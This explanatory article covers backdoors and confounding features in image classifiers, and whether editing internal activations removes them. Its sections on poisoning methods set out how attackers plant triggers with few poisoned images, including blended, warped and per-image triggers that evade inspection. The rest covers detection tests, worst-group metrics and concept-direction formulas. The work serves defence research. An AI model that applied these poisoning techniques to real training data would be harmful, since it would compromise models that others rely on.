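# Backdoors and Confounding Concepts in Image Classifiers, and Whether Editing Activations Removes Them

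## Image classifiers, poisoned data and internal activations

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "stop sign", "horse" or "carton". Most current classifiers are neural networks. A training procedure adjusts a network's weights, which are millions of numbers, until its outputs match the labels on a large collection of example images. Any feature that reliably accompanies a label helps produce that match, even if it has nothing to do with the object, so a network can learn to treat a sticker, a watermark or a stretch of water in the background as evidence of a class. An attacker can cause this by tampering with the training images, which creates a backdoor. It can also happen without an attacker if the collection was unbalanced from the start, and the misleading feature is then called a confounder. Retraining on better data is the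 obvious fix, but it takes computing time and requires data that the model's owner may not have. Researchers have therefore tried to reduce these demands by finding the unwanted association among the numbers that the trained network computes internally and editing it there.

### From pixels to class scores

A network works in layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers that the previous layer produced, multiplies it by weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function. In the notation of Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, an early and still much-used study of backdoors, layer $i$ computes

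$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

where $a_0$ is the image itself, $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the weights and constants, and $\phi$ is the non-linear function. The vector $a_i$ is the layer's activation. After the last layer a function called softmax turns the numbers into one score per class. The scores are positive and sum to one, and the class with the highest score is the answer.

In a convolutional network, each number in a layer depends only on a small window of the layer before. The weights for that window form a filter, and the network applies the same filter at every position, so each filter produces a map (a "channel") of where its pattern occurs. The digit classifier in *BadNets*, for example, takes a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels. Sixteen filters, each 5 pixels square, produce sixteen maps of 24 by 24, or 9,216 numbers. Averaging and another 32 filters reduce these to 32 maps of 4 by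 4. Two layers in which every output depends on every input then produce ten scores, one per digit. In larger networks, early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to shapes that combine them. Because the maps contain many numbers, some researchers keep only the average or maximum of each channel when they study a layer. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) treats this option as a setting to tune.

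The vision transformer, introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), applies the transformer, the architecture behind language models, to images with few changes. The model cuts the image into square patches, so a 224 by 224 pixel image with 16 by 16 pixel patches gives 196 of them. A linear map turns each patch into a vector, and the model adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. The result is called a token. The model places one extra token, [CLS], before the patch tokens. This token corresponds to no part of the image. It starts as a learned vector and collects information from the other tokens as it passes through the model, and the classification depends only on its final state.

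The base version of the model has 12 layers and tokens of 768 numbers. Each layer has two steps. Attention moves information between tokens, and then a small network, the MLP, processes every token separately. Writing $z_{\ell-1}$ for the tokens that enter layer $\ell$, and LN for a rescaling step, the layer computes

$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

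Each equation ends with an addition, so each step adds its output to the tokens it receives instead of replacing them. After twelve layers, a token is its starting vector plus 24 contributions. This running sum is called the residual stream. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a central state that all the components read from and write to. A vector that one step adds to the stream stays there unless a later step cancels it, so there is some reason to hope that it can be subtracted again. A sticker in the corner of a picture can affect the answer only if attention carries information about it from the corner patches to [CLS].

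"The activation" of a transformer layer can mean either the 768 numbers of the [CLS] token or the 151,296 numbers of all 197 tokens together. Karayalçin and colleagues edited both and got quite different results, so it matters which one an experiment used.

### Planted rules and accidental ones

Data poisoning means altering training images or their labels so that the trained model learns something its owner does not want. In the usual attack on a classifier, the attacker picks a trigger, adds it to a small share of the training images (the poisoning rate) and relabels those images as a target class. In the "clean-label" variant, the attacker adds the trigger but leaves the labels unchanged. A model trained on the resulting mix of poisoned and clean images learns a backdoor, a rule that assigns any image with the trigger to the target class, but still classifies other images normally.

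The standard example of a backdoor is a sticker on a traffic sign. Gu and colleagues poisoned the training set of a detector for American road signs with images of stop signs that had a small sticker of a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, all labelled as speed limits. The three resulting detectors classified between 90% and 94% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. On ordinary signs their average accuracy was 87% to 90%, compared with 90% for a detector trained on clean data. The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence.

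A confounder is a feature that occurs with a class in the training data but is not part of what defines it. The best-known example comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which examined classifiers for PASCAL VOC, a public benchmark of photographs. About a fifth of the benchmark's horse pictures had a source tag in the corner, and one classifier relied on the tag more than on the horse. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". They called this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse of around 1900 that supposedly could count but was responding to other cues.

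That classifier was an older type of model (a Fisher vector classifier), a detail often left out when the story is retold. The output of the deep neural network in the same study barely changed when the researchers cut the tag out of horse pictures, but the network did use the padding at the image border, often plain blue like the sky, as a sign of "aeroplane". A better example of neural networks relying on watermarks is the class "carton" in ImageNet. Many vision models train on this collection of 1.3 million photographs in a thousand classes. Carton pictures often have watermarks in Chinese characters, and according to *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022), a widely downloaded convolutional network, VGG16, uses them to predict "carton". *Mark My Words* (2023) found the same sensitivity in every popular ImageNet model it examined,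 and in many other classes.

Backdoors and confounders look similar inside the network, since in both cases a feature that should not matter shifts the scores towards a class. They differ in how the network learns them from the training data and in who knows about them.

### Who can poison the data

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model without having access to it. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who controls only the data, and who publishes a poisoned dataset on a public repository such as GitHub or Hugging Face and waits for others to train on it.

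A hired trainer has more power. A customer who lacks the computers to train a network sends the trainer the images and the network's design, and receives the finished weights. The trainer can poison the images, change the training settings or even set weights by hand. In Gu and colleagues' scenario, the customer does not fully trust the trainer and tests the model on private images before accepting it. This does not help much, because the private images do not contain the trigger and a well-made backdoor does not reduce accuracy on them.

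Someone who downloads a finished model is in a similar position, and adapting the model to a new task may not remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored classifier of American traffic signs and retrained its final layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The new model correctly classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs but 61.6% of those with the trigger.

Often no attacker is involved. The PASCAL VOC pictures came from an automatic crawl of Flickr, where photographers of horses often watermarked their work. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that neither the organisers nor the participants noticed for years. Delzer and Bender describe a higher-stakes case, a model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays by relying on markers specific to each hospital, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others. An owner can look through the data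 for a confounder, however tediously, and then collect examples with and without it, whereas the owner of a backdoored model usually does not know what the trigger is or whether there is one.

### Measuring an association and its repair

Several measures recur in this literature. Clean accuracy is the share of images without the trigger that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the target class. The test images should come from other classes, as in *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* (2022), because otherwise correctly classifying a triggered image from the target class would count as a successful attack. Recovered accuracy is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to their true class. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) call it robust accuracy in *BackdoorBench*, a large comparison of attacks and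 defences, and point out that it and the attack success rate sum to at most one. The sum can be lower because the model can assign an image to a class that is neither the target nor the true class.

Invented counts make the point. Take 1,000 triggered images from outside the target class, and two different edits to the same backdoored model:

| | Assigned to target class | Assigned to true class | Assigned to another class |
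|---|---|---|---|
| Before any edit | 970 | 20 | 10 |
| After edit A | 10 | 880 | 110 |
| After edit B | 10 | 310 | 680 |

Both edits cut the attack success rate from 97% to 1%, but the model classifies 88% of the triggered images correctly after edit A and only 31% after edit B. Edit B stops the attacker from choosing the model's answer, but the trigger still makes the model misclassify most images. A car would not be much safer if the trigger made it mistake a stop sign for a warning sign instead of a speed limit sign.

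Milder versions of this happen in practice. Karayalçin and colleagues edited eight backdoored vision transformers trained on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The average attack success rate fell from 99.0% to 1.3%, but recovered accuracy rose only to 56.4%, which is 14 percentage points below the 70.4% clean accuracy after the edit. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute this gap at least partly to the trigger covering or distorting part of the picture, which could lower accuracy even in a model without a backdoor. Showing triggered images to a model that never had a backdoor would test this. Gu and colleagues did so with their road signs, and the clean detector's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0% when the signs had a yellow square on them.

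The number of classes also has an effect. Across the defences in *BackdoorBench*, the share of triggered images classified as neither the target class nor the true one was larger on datasets with more classes. Part of this increase must come from ordinary difficulty, since models also make the most mistakes on the datasets with the most classes. But difficulty can't explain all of it, because the benchmark's road-sign dataset, with 43 classes, is easier than its ten-class dataset of small photographs and still showed the larger share.

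Average clean accuracy can also hide damage to the target class. If an edit stops the model from ever predicting that class, the attack success rate drops to zero, but with 200 equally common classes, clean accuracy falls by at most half a percentage point. Accuracy on clean images of the target class would reveal the problem, but few papers report it. Backdoors themselves can also lower this accuracy. In the stop-sign experiment with the bomb sticker, the backdoored detector's average clean accuracy was about 3 points below that of a detector trained without the backdoor, but its accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs, the target class, was 12 points lower.

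The usual measure for confounders is worst-group accuracy. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) divides the data into groups, one for each combination of class and confounder, and reports the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. The paper's Waterbirds dataset consists of photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds, mostly waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. Of the 4,795 training images, 56 show a waterbird on land. A network with standard training reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task was to recognise blond hair and the confounder was gender. Average accuracy was 94.8% and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%.

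Those results are for ordinary training, and methods that use group labels do far better. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists Group DRO, which trains against whichever group currently has the highest loss, at 91.4% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group and 93.5% on average. An edit that raises worst-group accuracy from 60% to 75% helps, but it remains well short of what retraining can achieve with group labels.

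### Removed, or only weakened

An edit that does well on all of these measures may have removed the association, so that the model now behaves like one that never learned it. It may also have only weakened the association. In that case, part of the mechanism that led from the feature to the class is still in the network, and the edit has made it weaker or blocked the route that the test images used.

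A low attack success rate could mean that an edit removed the backdoor or only that it disabled the trigger the researchers tested. Karayalçin and colleagues found that removing a single direction from a model's weights almost always eliminated the backdoor by this measure. Abad and colleagues object to the measure because, they argue, many different patterns can produce the same internal state as the original trigger, so a defence may neutralise the trigger and leave the backdoor in place. If they are right, testing an edit means looking for other inputs that still activate the backdoor. Such a search needs a network without a backdoor as a control, since a determined attacker can find small image changes that fool those networks too. With a confounder, no attacker is looking for a substitute trigger, and partial weakening may be good enough if accuracy on the worst group recovers.

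It also matters whether an edit acts during inference or changes the weights. An edit during inference, while the trained model is processing an image, leaves the weights as they are and adds a step that changes the activation between two layers. One example is P-ClArC, a correction for confounders that Anders and colleagues introduced in 2022 and that Delzer and Bender later compared with four other methods. It adds a layer to the network that acts on every image. An edit to the weights gives the owner an ordinary model file that needs no extra step. An edit during inference can also count as removal if it is equivalent to a change in the weights. When the extra step treats every image alike and consists of a projection or of subtracting a fixed vector, and the next layer begins with a multiplication by weights, one can usually fold the step into those weights and get exactly the same outputs.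 An edit applied only to some images cannot be folded into the weights this way. Karayalçin and colleagues subtracted the trigger's effect only from images that they knew to be triggered, which is a sound way to study a backdoor, but a defender would first have to know which images those are.

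## How a model learns a backdoor or a confounder

Training changes a network's weights a little at a time to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the network's scores are from the labels. The loss does not depend on whether the labels are true, so ordinary training can produce both backdoors and reliance on confounders. How strongly the network associates a misleading feature with a label depends largely on which images contain the feature and how those images are labelled.

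### Poisoning with false labels

The standard way to plant a backdoor is dirty-label poisoning, in which the attacker gives the poisoned images false labels. Gu and colleagues did this to their digit classifier in four steps:

1. They picked a random share of the training images.
2. They copied each one and added the trigger, either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner. They had checked that this corner was dark in the original images.
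3. They labelled the copies with the target class and added them to the training set.
4. They trained the network on the enlarged set.

The last step was mostly routine, but in some runs the training error did not settle until the researchers changed the learning rate or batch size. An attacker who only supplies data can't change either.

With the single pixel as trigger, they tried all 90 pairs of true and target digits. In the worst case, the model classified 0.09% of triggered images as something other than the target digit. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

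Suppose a picture of a 7 now appears in the training set twice, once unchanged with the label "7" and once with the bright pixel and the label "1". Only the pixel differs, so the network can match both labels only if its output depends on that pixel. A single response to the pixel reduces the loss on all the poisoned pictures at once, so they all push the weights in much the same direction, although the network could in principle memorise each one separately. No clean picture contains the trigger, so no training example contradicts the rule that the pixel means "1".

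A backdoored network can still use the rest of the image when the trigger is present. In another experiment, Gu and colleagues labelled each triggered digit as the next one up, so that a 3 became a 4. The trained network got only 0.56% of triggered images wrong by this rule, so it must still have recognised the original digits.

The researchers also found that some first-layer filters in the digit classifier responded specifically to the trigger. The road-sign detectors had no such filters, perhaps because the stickers appeared at many sizes and angles, but three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer were active only when a sticker was present. To test whether these neurons mattered, the researchers multiplied the weights leading into them by 20 before adapting the network to Swedish signs. Accuracy on triggered Swedish signs was 45.1%, which was 16.5 percentage points lower than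 without this change, and accuracy on clean ones was 68.3%, which was 6.6 points lower. The neurons therefore contributed to the backdoor, although the loss of clean accuracy suggests that they also affected how the network classified clean signs.

### What a trigger can look like

A fixed patch is easy to see if anyone looks through the training data. An attacker can make the trigger fainter by blending a pattern into the whole picture. If $x$ is the original image, $t$ the pattern and $a$ a number between 0 and 1, the triggered image is

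$$x' = (1-a)\,x + a\,t$$

With $a = 0.1$, a pixel of brightness 200 (out of 255) under a pattern pixel of brightness 50 becomes 185. A person may not notice this change, but a network can detect it because it follows the same pattern across thousands of pixels in every poisoned image. A patch is the special case in which $a$ is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020), an early version of the paper that introduced P-ClArC, uses the same formula to describe watermarks, with a separate $a$ for each pixel. A semi-transparent watermark therefore changes pixels in the same way as a blended trigger, although nobody added it to create a backdoor.

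A warp adds no pattern at all. *WaNet* (2021) bends the image slightly, as if it were printed on a rubber sheet. Each pixel position $p$ takes its colour from a point a short distance away,

$$x'(p) = x(p + d(p))$$

where the displacement $d$ is small and varies smoothly across the picture. Clear sky looks the same after the warp, while the edge of a wing moves a little, so the change in pixel values is different for every image. According to *WaNet*, people are bad at spotting such warps and networks are very good at it. The study also reports a complication. Some networks trained on warped images had a high attack success rate but had learned pixel-level side effects of the warping and not the warp itself. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't show which feature of the triggered images the network responds to.

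An attacker can also make the pattern depend on the input by training a second network to compute a separate pattern $t(x)$ for each image. Two triggered images may then have no altered pixels in common, and a defender who recovers the pattern from one image does not have the pattern for the next. Alternatively, an attacker can leave the pixels unchanged and relabel images that already contain some ordinary object.

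All of these triggers are used with false labels, and anyone who looks at a dog labelled "airplane" will see that the label is wrong. Clean-label poisoning avoids this by altering only images that already belong to the target class. But an airplane with a patch still looks like an airplane, so the patch is much less necessary for predicting the label. Clean-label attacks therefore often also distort the image to make its real content harder to use.

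The resulting dataset, like one with a natural confounder, contains a feature that occurs in only one class, on correctly labelled images. Here, however, someone added the feature deliberately.

### How many poisoned images it takes

Poisoning rates are hard to compare across papers because they are fractions of different totals. Gu and colleagues measured the poisoned share of the whole training set and found that 10% was enough to backdoor their digit classifier. Larger shares made the trigger more reliable but increased the error on clean images.

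Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give the poisoning rate as a percentage of the target class. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes, and added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to one class. They call these rates 5% and 10%, but the added images amount to only about 0.5% and 1% of the whole training set. The triggers were single pixels or small X and L shapes, in random colours and positions. Across the 18 triggers reported for their main network, the attack success rate averaged 94% with 250 poisoned images and 97% with 500. The least effective trigger gained the most, rising from 74% to 90%. In a VGG network, which has a different design, 250 images were often too few to install the backdoor.

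Far lower poisoning rates can be enough. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) attacked face recognition systems without knowing the network or having access to its training data. About 50 poisoned photographs among some 600,000, or one in 12,000, gave an attack success rate above 90%. One trigger was a particular pair of reading glasses. The system identified different people wearing that pair as the target person, but a different pair had no effect. Five poisoned photographs were enough for a narrower attack, in which only images similar to one particular picture activate the backdoor.

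The number of poisoned images needed depends on the trigger, the network and the training settings, and several of these differ between the studies, so the results do not give a general threshold. But the rates are low enough that someone who inspects a random sample of the data could easily miss every poisoned image. For example, a random sample of 1,000 photographs from the face dataset has about an 8% chance of including at least one of the 50 poisoned ones.

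### A confounder tilts the decision boundary

With a confounder there are no false labels to force the association, and it is less obvious why a network should learn it at all. Anders and colleagues illustrate the reason with logistic regression, a model simple enough to draw on paper. It computes a weighted sum of the input's features and converts it into a probability:

$$f(x) = \sigma(w^\top x + b), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

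The decision boundary is the line where the weighted sum is zero and the model is undecided between the two classes.

In their example, every data point has two coordinates. The vertical coordinate separates class A from class B, and the horizontal one carries no information about the class. A model trained on this data learns a horizontal boundary halfway between the classes. The researchers then add an artifact to some of the points in class A, which moves those points to the right, and train again. The new boundary still classifies every training point correctly, but it has rotated and now depends on both coordinates.

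The rotation happens because training continues to reduce the loss after all the answers are correct. In an invented example, each point has coordinates (artifact, signal), and a positive sum means class A. Ordinary A points lie at (0, 1), A points with the artifact at (3, 1), and B points at (0, −1). With weights (0, 2) and $b = 0$, the sums are 2, 2 and −2, so the model classifies every point correctly. With weights (1, 2), the sums are 2, 5 and −2. The answers are the same, but the model is more confident about the A points with the artifact, and their loss falls from 0.127 to 0.007.

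The error appears only on B points with the artifact, which the training set lacks. Such a point lies at (3, −1). The original weights give it a sum of −2, which is correct, but the new weights give it 3 − 2 = 1, so the model assigns it to class A. A test set that also lacks these points will not reveal the error.

The same picture shows how a backdoor differs from a confounder. Suppose an attacker adds training points at (3, −1) and labels them A. The model gets these points wrong unless the artifact's weight is more than a third of the signal's weight. With the confounded data, the model makes no training errors even if the artifact's weight is zero, and using the artifact only makes it somewhat more confident.

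Networks vary a good deal in how strongly they learn a confounder in their training data, and some may not learn it at all. Anders and colleagues coloured 20% of the training images of one handwritten digit, left all other images white, and trained a small network. They repeated this for each of the ten digits, using a different colour each time. All the networks classified 98% to 99% of ordinary test images correctly. When the researchers coloured every test image, accuracy dropped below 30% for five of the ten networks, which tended to answer with the digit that had been coloured in training. Two other networks had barely learned the colour, if at all. Because the digit and the colour changed together, the experiment can't show which of them caused the difference.

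### Poisoned images as outliers

Tran and colleagues developed a test, called spectral signatures, that looks for poisoned images in a network's activations. The owner trains the network on the suspect data and then examines one class at a time. Let $a(x_i)$ be the activation of image $x_i$ at a late layer, and $\bar a$ the average activation of all images with that label. Let $v$ be the direction, of length one, along which the activations of the class vary most (the top right singular vector of the matrix of differences from the average). Each image receives the outlier score

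$$\tau_i = \big((a(x_i) - \bar a)\cdot v\big)^2$$

An image gets a high score if it is far from the average along $v$ in either direction. The owner discards the highest-scoring images and trains a new network on the rest.

The test relies on the poisoned images being what stretches the class along $v$. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the class is poisoned, and $\Delta$ is the difference between the average activations of clean and poisoned images, the covariance of the whole class is

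$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\,\Sigma_{\text{poisoned}} + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^\top$$

The last term is extra variance along the line that joins the two averages. If it is large enough, $v$ points roughly along that line and the poisoned images stand out. Tran and colleagues prove that $\|\Delta\|^2 \ge 6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$ is sufficient, where $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. This condition requires the two averages to be at least about $7.7\sigma$ apart if a tenth of the class is poisoned, and about $11\sigma$ if a twentieth is. They describe the constant 6 as somewhat arbitrary, so the test can also work at smaller distances.

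In their experiments the separation was usually wide. Adding poisoned cars to the class "cat" raised the largest singular value, which measures the spread along $v$, from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031. With 500 poisoned images, the test missed at most seven for any of the 18 triggers. With 250, it missed at most 57, and that was for the least effective backdoor, which had a 74% attack success rate. The test still worked when the researchers merged cats and dogs into a single class, "pets", which has two natural subgroups.

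The test failed on raw pixels, however, because a single altered pixel is small compared with the ordinary differences between pictures. By the late layers, the network has amplified the pixel's effect into one of the largest differences within the class. This amplification also makes it plausible that editing activations could suppress a backdoor.

### The same patch as a confounder and as a backdoor

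Anders and colleagues used this test to compare the two cases. They added the same grey patch of 3 by 3 pixels to images in two versions of CIFAR-10. In the confounder version, they put the patch on 25% of the airplane images and did not change the labels. In the backdoor version, they put it on 10% of all images and changed the labels of those images to "airplane". They trained the same kind of small network on each version and ranked the images by outlier score.

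The researchers measured how well a ranking picks out the patched images using the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patched image scores higher than a randomly chosen unpatched one, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The paper gives percentages for the patched images, and the counts below assume the standard 50,000 training images.

| | Confounder version | Backdoor version |
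|---|---|---|
| Patched images | 1,250 | 5,000 |
| Share of the training set | 2.5% | 10% |
| Labels of patched images | Correct ("airplane") | Changed to "airplane" |
| Patched share of images labelled "airplane" | 25% | About half |
| Clean accuracy | 49.1% | 46.6% |
| AUC of the outlier test | Barely above 0.5 | 1.0 |

Anders and colleagues offer an explanation based on competing evidence. In a patched image of a dog labelled "airplane", the patch is the only feature that supports the label, and it has to outweigh everything in the picture that indicates a dog. In a patched image of an airplane, the wings and sky already support the label.

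Logistic regression illustrates how large this difference can be. Each image changes the weights in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model currently assigns to the image's label. Suppose an airplane's visible content contributes 5 to the sum for "airplane", and a dog's contributes −5. Before the patch has any weight, $p$ is 0.993 for the patched airplane and 0.007 for the relabelled dog. The dog therefore changes the patch's weight about 150 times as much as the airplane does, and its effect stays large until the patch contributes more than 5.

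At the start of training, though, the model has learned nothing about wings or fur. Both sums are near zero and $p$ is close to one half for both images, so they affect the weights about equally. A confounder can gain weight then, particularly if it is easier to learn than the real content. Delzer and Bender use the term "simplicity bias" for networks' tendency to rely on whichever predictive features are easiest to fit, and mention background textures, colour casts and watermarks as typical examples of such features.

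One weakness of the comparison is that it changes the number of patched images as well as their labels, with four times as many in the backdoor version. The number alone probably does not explain the result, because Tran and colleagues detected nearly all of their poisoned images with only 500 in the dataset, while 1,250 went undetected here. However, they used a different and much better network.

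The result could also be at chance level because the network never learned the confounder, which would leave the test no association to detect. Anders and colleagues report accuracy only on images without the patch, and do not say how often the network classified patched dogs as airplanes. Their experiment with coloured digits shows that a network sometimes does not use a confounder at all.

The perfect AUC is a little puzzling because the outlier score measures distance from the average in either direction. If about half of a class has the patch, the average lies roughly midway between patched and unpatched images, so both groups should get similar scores. The paper does not explain this, but perhaps the researchers scored all the training images together, in which case the patched ones would be only a tenth of the total.

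Finally, the result comes from one small network, with two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, trained for only five passes through the data. It classified fewer than half of the clean images correctly, while Tran and colleagues' main network reached 92% to 93% on the same dataset. A network that recognises airplanes poorly gains more from relying on the patch than a good one would, so the result may not carry over to better classifiers.

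*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tried spectral signatures, a test for detecting poisoned images, on an attack that, unlike the one Tran and colleagues studied, does not rely on mislabelled images with a visible trigger. The class under attack had 800 clean images and 100 poisoned ones. Although the researchers specified which class to examine and let the test flag 135 images, it found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of classes, and almost half in the best case. The paper attributes this to the poisoned images lying close to the clean images of the class in activation space.

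The outlier test seems to depend more on false labels than on malicious intent. A natural confounder is unlikely to lie along the direction in which a class varies most. An owner needs another way to find it, such as comparing images known to contain the confounder with images without it, or clustering explanations of the network's predictions.

### Confounders in ImageNet and in medical images

Anders and colleagues used that kind of clustering on VGG16 and ImageNet, and found many confounders besides the watermarks on cartons. Many pictures of laptops show almost the same computer-rendered lid, from the same angle, on a white background. Some mountain bike pictures share a grey border and a watermark. The network associated "stole" (a kind of shawl) with the heads of shop mannequins, and "swimming trunks" with men's bare upper bodies.

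Such features vary widely in how much they affect predictions. The researchers added several of them, one at a time, to every test image from 100 classes and measured the accuracy of a network given only ordinary further training. The outlines of jigsaw pieces made accuracy collapse, and the Chinese characters from the carton pictures also clearly lowered it. A watermark from garbage truck pictures and the rounded corners of some stole pictures had little effect.

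The jigsaw example also shows that what counts as a confounder can be debatable. A finished puzzle looks like whatever picture is printed on it, so the outlines of the pieces may be the only thing that makes it a puzzle. Anders and colleagues treat the outlines as an artifact, but acknowledge that the decision often depends on knowledge of the subject and on what one expects of the model. A backdoor requires no such judgement, because a yellow square is never part of what makes a sign a speed limit sign.

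ISIC 2019, a public collection of skin lesion photographs, includes pictures with colourful plasters next to the lesion. According to Anders and colleagues, the plasters occur only in the largest class, melanocytic nevus, the ordinary benign mole. A network that treats a plaster as evidence of a mole could classify a melanoma with a plaster beside it as harmless. The researchers trained a VGG16 network on this collection and it reached 82% accuracy, but they tested it on a tenth of the same collection, where a plaster still indicated the right answer.

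Delzer and Bender describe a similar problem in tissue samples, where networks "detected" cancer from laboratory- or scanner-specific staining patterns that happened to accompany malignant samples. Unlike a plaster, which one can crop out or paint over, a stain colours the whole sample, including the cells a pathologist would examine, so cropping can't remove it.

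## Finding the direction of an unwanted concept

An unwanted concept that can't be cropped out of an image, such as a stain, may shift the network's activations in much the same way in every image that has it. An edit can counteract this shift, but it requires a concept direction, which is a vector in the layer's activation space that points along the shift. Researchers estimate this vector from two groups of images, one with the concept and one without. The estimate depends on the formula, the layer, and how well the two groups match in everything except the concept.

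### Three formulas

Let $a(x)$ be the activation of image $x$ at the chosen layer, $X^+$ the images with the concept and $X^-$ the images without it.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, wanted to measure how much a concept such as "striped" matters when a network recognises a zebra. They trained a linear classifier to tell the activations of striped pictures from those of random pictures, and took the vector perpendicular to its decision boundary. They called this a concept activation vector. As in logistic regression, the boundary is where $w^\top a(x) + b$ equals zero, so the vector is simply the weights $w$. Later work has mostly used a support vector machine (SVM), which chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise

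$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\;1-t_i(w^\top a(x_i)+b)\big)+\lambda\|w\|$$

where $t_i$ is $+1$ for images with the concept and $-1$ for the others. The first term penalises images that lie on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The second keeps the weights small, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

The second formula needs no training. It subtracts one group's average activation from the other's:

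$$v = \frac{1}{|X^+|}\sum_{x\in X^+}a(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|X^-|}\sum_{x\in X^-}a(x)$$

Someone who can add the trigger to any image can use pairs instead. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Kill it with FIRE*, took 100 images, inserted a known trigger into each, and averaged the changes in activation:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(a(x_i^{\text{trig}})-a(x_i)\big)$$

An average of differences equals the difference of the averages, so this is still a difference of group means. But both groups now contain the same pictures, so whatever else is in those pictures cancels out.

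The length of a difference of means is also useful because it gives the average size of the shift, which the length of a classifier's weight vector does not. This matters for a subtraction edit, which has to subtract the right amount, but not for a projection edit, which needs only the direction.

### An example with two axes

Suppose a layer computes only two numbers per image. The first helps the network recognise the true class, and the second responds to a confounder. Clean images average (1, 0.5) and confounded images average (1, 4.5). Within each group, both numbers have variance 1 and their correlation is −0.75, so an image with a high first number tends to have a low second one.

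The difference of means is (0, 4), or (0, 1) when scaled to length one. It points straight along the confounder's axis.

Linear discriminant analysis, a classifier with an exact solution, multiplies this difference by the inverse of the covariance matrix:

$$w \;\propto\; \begin{pmatrix}1&-0.75\\-0.75&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}0\\4\end{pmatrix}=\frac{1}{0.4375}\begin{pmatrix}3\\4\end{pmatrix}$$

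Scaled to length one, this is (0.6, 0.8), which is about 37 degrees from the mean difference and has a large component along the useful first axis. The tilt makes the classifier more accurate, as the following figures show for normally distributed activations and a cut-off halfway between the groups.

| | Mean difference (0, 1) | Classifier (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the group averages along the vector | 4.0 | 3.2 |
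| Standard deviation within a group along the vector | 1.0 | 0.53 |
| Distance in standard deviations | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Images on the wrong side of the cut-off | 2.3% | 0.1% |

An image that is 1 above average on the first axis is typically 0.75 below average on the second, so a confounded image of this kind looks a little less confounded than it is. The classifier compensates by adding 0.75 times the first number to the second, which cancels most of this variation. The first axis therefore helps to detect the confounder even though the confounder does not change it. An edit along (0.6, 0.8) would also change the first number, which the network needs for the true class.

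The classifier's vector also depends on the units of each axis. If the second number were ten times as large for every image, the confounder would shift activations by (0, 40), and the mean difference would still point along (0, 1). But the classifier would need only a tenth of the weight on that axis to give the same output, so its vector would become (0.75, 0.1), or about (0.99, 0.13) at length one, which points almost entirely along the useful axis. Rescaling every axis to the same spread before training prevents this, but people who compute concept activation vectors often skip that step.

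### The pattern-based vector

*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) raised both problems and proposed a different estimator. The idea comes from brain imaging, where researchers had noticed that a linear classifier's weights mix the signal of interest with "distractors", any other variation that helps to separate the groups. Pahde and colleagues prove that logistic regression and SVMs share the tendency in the example, favouring the vector along which the data vary less when two vectors separate the group averages equally well.

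Their remedy is to turn the regression round. A classifier predicts the label from the activations. The pattern-based vector comes from predicting each number in the activation from the label, which gives

$$h^{\text{pat}}=\frac{\operatorname{cov}[a(x),t]}{\operatorname{var}[t]}$$

With yes/no labels, the ratio of covariance to variance is the familiar difference of group means. Let $t$ be 1 for images with the concept and 0 for the rest, and let $p$ be the share of images with it. The covariance is then $p(1-p)$ times the difference of means, and the variance of $t$ is $p(1-p)$, so that factor cancels. The more general formula also accepts graded labels and lets an analyst add constraints, such as requiring most entries of the vector to be zero. Independent noise on an axis does not change the vector on average.

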